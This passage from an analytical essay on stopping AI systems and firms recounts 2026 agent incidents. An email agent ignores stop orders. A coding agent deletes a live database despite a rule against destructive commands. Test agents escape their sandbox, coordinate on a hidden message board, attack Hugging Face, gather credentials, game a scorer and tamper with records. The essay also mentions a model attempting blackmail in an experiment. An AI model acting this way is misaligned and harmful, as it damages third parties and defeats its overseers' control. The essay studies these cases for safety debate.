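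The agent obeyed none of the three orders it received, but the screenshots do not establish that it resisted being stopped. The model may have processed her messages and disregarded them, or it may not have read them while it was busy. The agent later apologised and admitted breaking her rule, but this is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can write a fitting apology whatever the cause was. Nothing in the reports suggests that it tried to protect itself when she went to the computer.

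In April, another agent did its damage too quickly for anyone to tell it to stop. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when its login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. The volume held the company's live database and its backups. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours.

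The agent should have stopped when it reached the login problem. It resembles the agents in *Instrumental Choices*, which mostly broke rules when the permitted route was blocked. Wiener's inequality fits this case much better than the broom does, because there was no long activity to interrupt. Nobody can notice, understand and prevent a deletion in nine seconds, so even a stop command that worked perfectly would have been useless.

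The founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports his complaints that the hosting company let a single request erase the data and the backups without asking for confirmation, and that the agent's access extended far beyond the test copy. A confirmation step would have made the agent wait for a person, which is the kind of remedy Wiener's argument calls for. The company has since recovered its data.

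### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident was much larger. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It ran the agents on isolated computers without internet access, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

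METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

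Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the test offered them no safe way to report that a task was broken.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and had gone after the answers. The later investigation found, however, that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. They kept going because they had read a published description of the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn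 how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so most of the agents could have handed in their answers and passed. Some went on for days after they had them.

This resembles Bostrom's machine, which has made its million paperclips but keeps working because it may have miscounted. The agents had the result and used other people's computers to try to reduce their remaining doubt. However, Bostrom's machine has only a tiny doubt left, while these agents had good reason to think they would fail. They could find out only by submitting, which would end their run. In that respect they were more like Minsky's machine.

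Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis ended with an offer to write up a partial result, but the July agents are evidence in the other direction. Some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted of agents with almost any goal. But individual agents put little weight on their own survival, the best-known instrumental goal. In a summary of the investigation, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) describes how they recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted.

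The agents understood what their owner wanted. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on for the sake of the goal. Another paused over the harm it might do, then took a fellow agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as authorisation. Others refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". The agents also had their own commands for telling each other to hold or stop, which some obeyed and others ignored. Unlike these agents, Goethe's broom has no second thoughts and never leaves its task to look for useful things elsewhere.

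### Whether attempts to end it worked

People had several chances to end the activity before they did. The dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What people did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training | The activity continued |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that stopping it was not required | The agents' activity crashed a shared service on 4 July |
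| 5–7 July | OpenAI took the service offline, removed the agents' access, made repairs and restarted the tests | By 8 July agents had a new board and internet access |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the intruders and stopped them on its own systems | Agents were already attacking OpenAI's internal network |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the test runs and blocked the test | Those runs ended |
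| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down all work with that family of models | One overlooked version ran until 29 July |

Stopping the runs worked. Earlier repairs had failed because they removed the agents' tools and then started more agents on the same impossible tasks. Traces left by earlier agents also caused problems. On 19 July, agents running a different model found leftover keys and used them to regain control of the shared service.

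In its account of its response, OpenAI does not mention any order to the agents to stop or any attempt by them to prevent the shutdown. The incident is therefore poor evidence about whether agents resist being stopped, but strong evidence that they can work around other kinds of control. The agents in this incident did try to tamper with records of what they had done. According to Greenblatt, they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

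The main failure was late intervention. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the shutdown, and the owner could have stopped the machine on any of those days, as in Wiener's bottle factory. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. The company now expects staff to pause an agent after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which gives them a way to finish without succeeding that they lacked in July.

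### Why commentators reached for Goethe's poem

Three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the Foundation for American Innovation opened a commentary with the lines in which Goethe's apprentice cries to his master that the spirits he summoned are ignoring him. The foundation wrote that the poem captures the current state of AI alignment. In September, Florez's *Cómo el poema de la escoba obediente de Goethe de 1797 predijo* (2026) credited the "obedient broom" with predicting the problem of controlling AI.

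The comparison with the sorcerer's apprentice in *Fantasia* is attractive because the events are similar. Somebody competent set up a useful job and lost control of it. There were many agents rather than one, like the brooms that grow from the splinters, and the first attempt to deal with them resembled the apprentice's blow with the axe. Most readers also know the story, so a writer can use it to explain an incident whose technical details take dozens of pages.

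But the poem suggests that the machine ignored its owner's order to stop. That fits Yue's three minutes with her inbox. In July nobody gave such an order, although OpenAI could end the runs whenever it decided to. The word "obedient" does not fit either, because Goethe's broom does exactly the job it was given, while the July agents left theirs and broke into another company. De Backer changed his mind about the comparison for a related reason. He used to worry that the spirits would turn on the people who summoned them, and now thinks that the apprentice is the problem.

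Other writers object to the idea of machines turning on their owners. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures the real issues. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, argues that the idea is contradictory, because a rogue AI would have to be intelligent enough to handle any situation yet unable to see when carrying out a command has become absurd. The essay describes language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story they are in and cannot question it, and it interprets the attack on Hugging Face as showing the limits of their intelligence.

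This describes the agent that dropped its objections when it read "GO" well. It is less convincing about the agents that read the same message board and declined to join in, since they did question the plot. Even if it is true, a system that can break into a well-defended company but cannot consider whether it should is still dangerous, and Archer and Suhendra agree that such systems pose risks.

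### How much four cases can prove

All four cases became public because something went wrong. Agents that tidy an inbox and stop don't make the news, and Yue's job made her case especially newsworthy. Her case shows that agents can fail to stop when they should, but without a count of the inboxes that agents have handled safely, we can infer almost nothing from it about how often this happens.

The July incident has better numbers, but the share of agents that attacked depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them. They were about 58 per cent of the 1,200 agents that used the message board. The lower figure partly reflects a lack of opportunity, because agents that never found the board, or that had tasks they could solve, had little occasion to misbehave.

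The conditions were also unusual. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, its tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is strong evidence that the behaviour depends on the setting and that ordinary safeguards help. But the incident was not isolated. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have also reported agents breaking out of their test environments. And when companies run agents on a huge scale, even a very low failure rate produces many failures, since one failure per million runs adds up to a thousand in a billion runs.

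People stopped the agents in every case that lasted long enough for anyone to intervene. The owner broke off the nine-day conversation, Yue killed the processes and OpenAI shut down its model. None of the agents had made itself impossible to switch off, so the cases don't support the most frightening version of the story. They give more support to Wiener's version, in which the switch works but people use it too late. Yue was in the wrong place to use it sooner. The OpenAI staff who examined the test on 27 June knew that agents were using an improvised message board, and they let the test continue.

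## Firms and rivalries as the thing that cannot be stopped

The OpenAI staff who let their test continue in June had a working way to stop it. Some writers think cases like this show that the old stories of an optimiser that never has enough describe companies and markets better than they describe machines.

Ted Chiang's December 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with an AI, described by Elon Musk, that picks strawberries, keeps improving itself, and might end up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang, a science fiction writer, used to find it odd that such a clever machine could not step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea, as almost every adult has done. He calls this ability "insight". Then he realised that corporations lack it too. The people who run them presumably have insight, but the market does not reward them for using it.

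Another science fiction writer, Charlie Stross (2017), made a similar argument that month in *Dude, you broke the future!*, which calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. Whatever its business, a firm has to make money to avoid going bust or being taken over by a bigger one. Stross treats car makers, oil companies and road builders as one system that sells cars and, as a side effect, kills about one and a quarter million people a year in accidents.

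Nicholas Carr, quoted in Nielsen's *Is AI the Paperclip?* (2026), reads Bostrom's tale as a fable "about people making AIs", who are harvesting the world's resources to improve them. According to De Backer, Anthropic said in February that the AI industry would need at least fifty gigawatts of power. But Anthropic also promised to cover the increases in electricity prices that its data centres cause, whereas a paperclip maximiser would compensate its neighbours only if that led to more paperclips than robbing them.

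Chiang goes further than the comparison allows when he treats it as a reason to doubt the danger from AI. He thinks that billionaires fear a ruthless machine because they are ruthless themselves. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He adds that the idea of dangerous AI came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later. Some of his readers answered that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. That is a fair reading of most of the essay, and someone can worry about both capitalism and AI.

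### What a firm maximises, and when it has enough

The comparison needs a counterpart to the utility function, and its supporters disagree about what that is. Chiang emphasises market share, Stross emphasises revenue, and O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* blames short-term shareholder value. These aims can conflict. Uber, for example, gave up money to gain market share when it subsidised drivers to push out rivals. Stross himself says that real firms have several aims at once, including whatever their current bosses want. A firm is therefore a poor match for Bostrom's machine, which has only one goal.

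Stross compares making money to breathing, because a firm must make money whatever its other goals are. This is an example of instrumental convergence. The comparison explains why firms try to survive but not why they keep growing, since people don't try to breathe as much as possible.

The stock market supplies a better explanation, which appears in Salon (2026). A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors mark it down sharply when they stop expecting growth. A standard formula shows how sharply:

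share price = next year's payout / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a share will pay $10 next year and investors require a return of 10 per cent. If they expect the payout to grow by 8 per cent a year indefinitely, the share is worth 10 / (0.10 − 0.08) = $500. If they then stop expecting growth, it is worth 10 / 0.10 = $100, and the owners lose four-fifths of the value of their shares even though the company is as profitable as before.

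A company with such shareholders has no completion test, because no level of profit counts as enough. This comes from how the company raises money and is not true of every business. The owner of a village bakery, for example, can decide that one shop is enough.

### What can stop a firm

There are more ways to stop a company than to stop Goethe's broom. Shareholders can vote to wind a company up, a court can order it to close, and creditors can force it into bankruptcy. Stross reports that a typical company on the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted about 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts fewer than 20.

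Bankruptcy can stop a firm, but it depends on whether the firm can pay its debts, so a firm that profits from harming other people may never face it. When a firm does fail, its rivals take over its customers and the industry carries on, so stopping one car maker is much easier than stopping car production.

The law can forbid the harm itself. Stross recalls that brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra in the 1930s, and that seat belts were not standard in the 1950s. He credits regulation with making cars far safer, and it did so without closing the industry. But he describes two ways regulation fails. The first is that it lags behind technology. The European Union's rule on cookie notices arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track visitors. The second is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. Governments need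 regulators who understand the technology, and most people who do have worked in the industry.

Firms also spend money lobbying against rules that would restrict them, and they can sometimes persuade a government to change the law. This is closer to resisting being stopped than anything in the stories of brooms and mills, since a broom cannot change the word that stops it.

### People who can refuse

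A natural reply is that companies, unlike Soares's broom, consist of people who understand what they are doing and can refuse to do it or resign. These people also have consciences, and the law can punish them.

Alexander answers that knowledge has little effect without a reason to act on it. Facebook "knows" that people value real friendships, he writes, because everyone who works there knows it, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge. Häggström made the same distinction about the paperclip maximiser.

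In September 2026 a resignation tested what refusal can do in the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. De Backer observes that Goethe's poem has no character like Coxon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he mostly agreed with Coxon, and within four days the heads of rival companies had endorsed a proposal to slow down. De Backer complains that the industry agrees with such warnings every time and carries on building.

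People who continue developing AI say competition leaves them little choice. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include company leaders such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

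Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) report in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes slowing AI this way. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to slow down. The numbers give the value of each outcome to the first company.

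| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First company slows down | 8 | 0 |
| First company races | 10 | 3 |

Racing is better for the first company whatever its rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and get 3 each, although they could have had 8 each. If a law fines companies 4 points for racing, racing is worth 6 or −1, and slowing down is better in both columns.

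This explains why people who run AI companies might sincerely ask for a law that restricts them. But a fine of 1 point would change nothing, and neither would a large fine that a company expected to avoid. Competition between countries can also weaken the law, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to keep the fine small.

### A switch that nobody presses

Wiener worried about machines too fast for people to interrupt. AI companies raise a different problem, because they may have plenty of time to intervene and still do nothing. *Anthropic's Jack Clark* (Constantin, 2026) describes a BBC interview in which Clark said that most AI companies have ways to shut down their systems. He asked whether the law should require a "kill switch", and whether an outside party should be able to verify that it works.

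De Backer, writing the next day, thinks this misses the difficulty. Unlike Goethe's apprentice, who forgot the word that stops the broom, the AI companies know how to stop their systems, but they would lose the most by doing so. An inspector could confirm that a switch cuts the power, but not that an executive would use it a week before an important product launch.

De Backer had just read Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and could find nobody in it with the power to halt anything. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with China, but he said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. He also wanted the United States to widen its lead over China, which would give American companies more room to slow down. De Backer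 compares this to the apprentice reaching for the axe. The comparison fits a plan to build faster, but several of the measures Amodei lists, such as chip export controls and better protection against theft, would widen the lead by slowing China down.

Amodei's next essay partly answers the complaint about power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law based on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

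- companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a leading model or to use it internally;
- the government or licensed testers would examine models, and could block both their release and further training inside the company;
- outside evaluators would have access like that of employees;
- companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one;
- models above certain levels of capability could go ahead only with matching gains in safety.

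A law granting the power to block training would let someone who does not profit from continuing decide whether to stop. Until such a law exists, companies make that decision. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely.

Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later ones more capable. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. These steps are evidence against the prediction in the subtitle of De Backer's essay that nobody in AI will ever feel obliged to use the switch. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose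 by about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but shareholders evidently do not always react badly to a delay.

The steps are also small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there are six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would then gain 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days at first, which on the same assumption would gain 12 to 18 months. That is close to the "extra year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the danger. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

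Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. The numbers in the table would not change his mind, since they cover only the company's own gains and losses. His opponents can reply that a company that stops alone may leave the work to others who are less careful. Amodei fears that those others would include authoritarian governments. In autumn 2026 this became a public argument over a proposal called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which Häggström supports and Alexander wrote against.

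### The case against pacing

Leaving a switch unused is a failure only if somebody should have used it, and many people with power over the industry think nobody should. De Backer reports that President Trump called the September warnings a hoax and described a conspiracy against AI and data centres from which only China benefits. Trump also wrote that the only guardrails AI needs are a strong and smart president. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says Republicans in Congress have largely followed his lead. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and seem more willing to legislate.

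The word "hoax" is hard to reconcile with the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The point about China is more serious and follows the same logic as the staff letter, since a country that slows down alone may give up its lead without making the world safer. If AI is going to cure diseases, as Amodei himself expects, delay would also postpone those cures. The White House has not rejected every precaution. Amodei says that its accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators, and he welcomes the hotline it has set up with China for reporting incidents.

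Another objection is that rules like Amodei's would benefit established companies such as Anthropic. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture for supporting regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can afford testers and lawyers more easily than a newcomer can, and Stross warned in 2017 that captured regulators may raise barriers to keep new companies out. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

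Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, however, so it would spare most newcomers until they caught up. The waiting period would hurt the leader most, because the leader would have to leave its best model idle while others closed the gap. The rules on testing and safety are easier to turn into a barrier to newcomers, and much would depend on who wrote the standards. But a rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it, just as requiring seat belts would be good even if a seat belt maker had lobbied for it.

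### When the device might resist as well

All this concerns the owners, and a machine could carry on for years because of them without resisting at all. The chance that a dangerous device stops in time is

P(people give the order in time) × P(the device stops, given the order)

If people give the order in half of the cases that call for it, and the device obeys 99 per cent of the time, it stops in 49.5 per cent of them. Perfect obedience would raise this only to 50 per cent, while getting people to give the order in 90 per cent of cases would raise it to about 89 per cent. But if the device always disables its switch, even an owner who always gives the order cannot stop it. Chiang and Stross give no reason to think that a machine would or would not do this, so the arguments about Russell's coffee robot are unaffected.

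Competition may still affect both numbers. If customers pay more for agents that finish difficult jobs, companies have a reason to train agents to persist, and the agents in July showed what persistence can lead to when a task is impossible. A device can also make the order less likely without touching the switch. It might do this deliberately, as Claude did when it tried to blackmail the supervisor in Anthropic's experiment, or it might earn so much money that its owner keeps putting off the decision.
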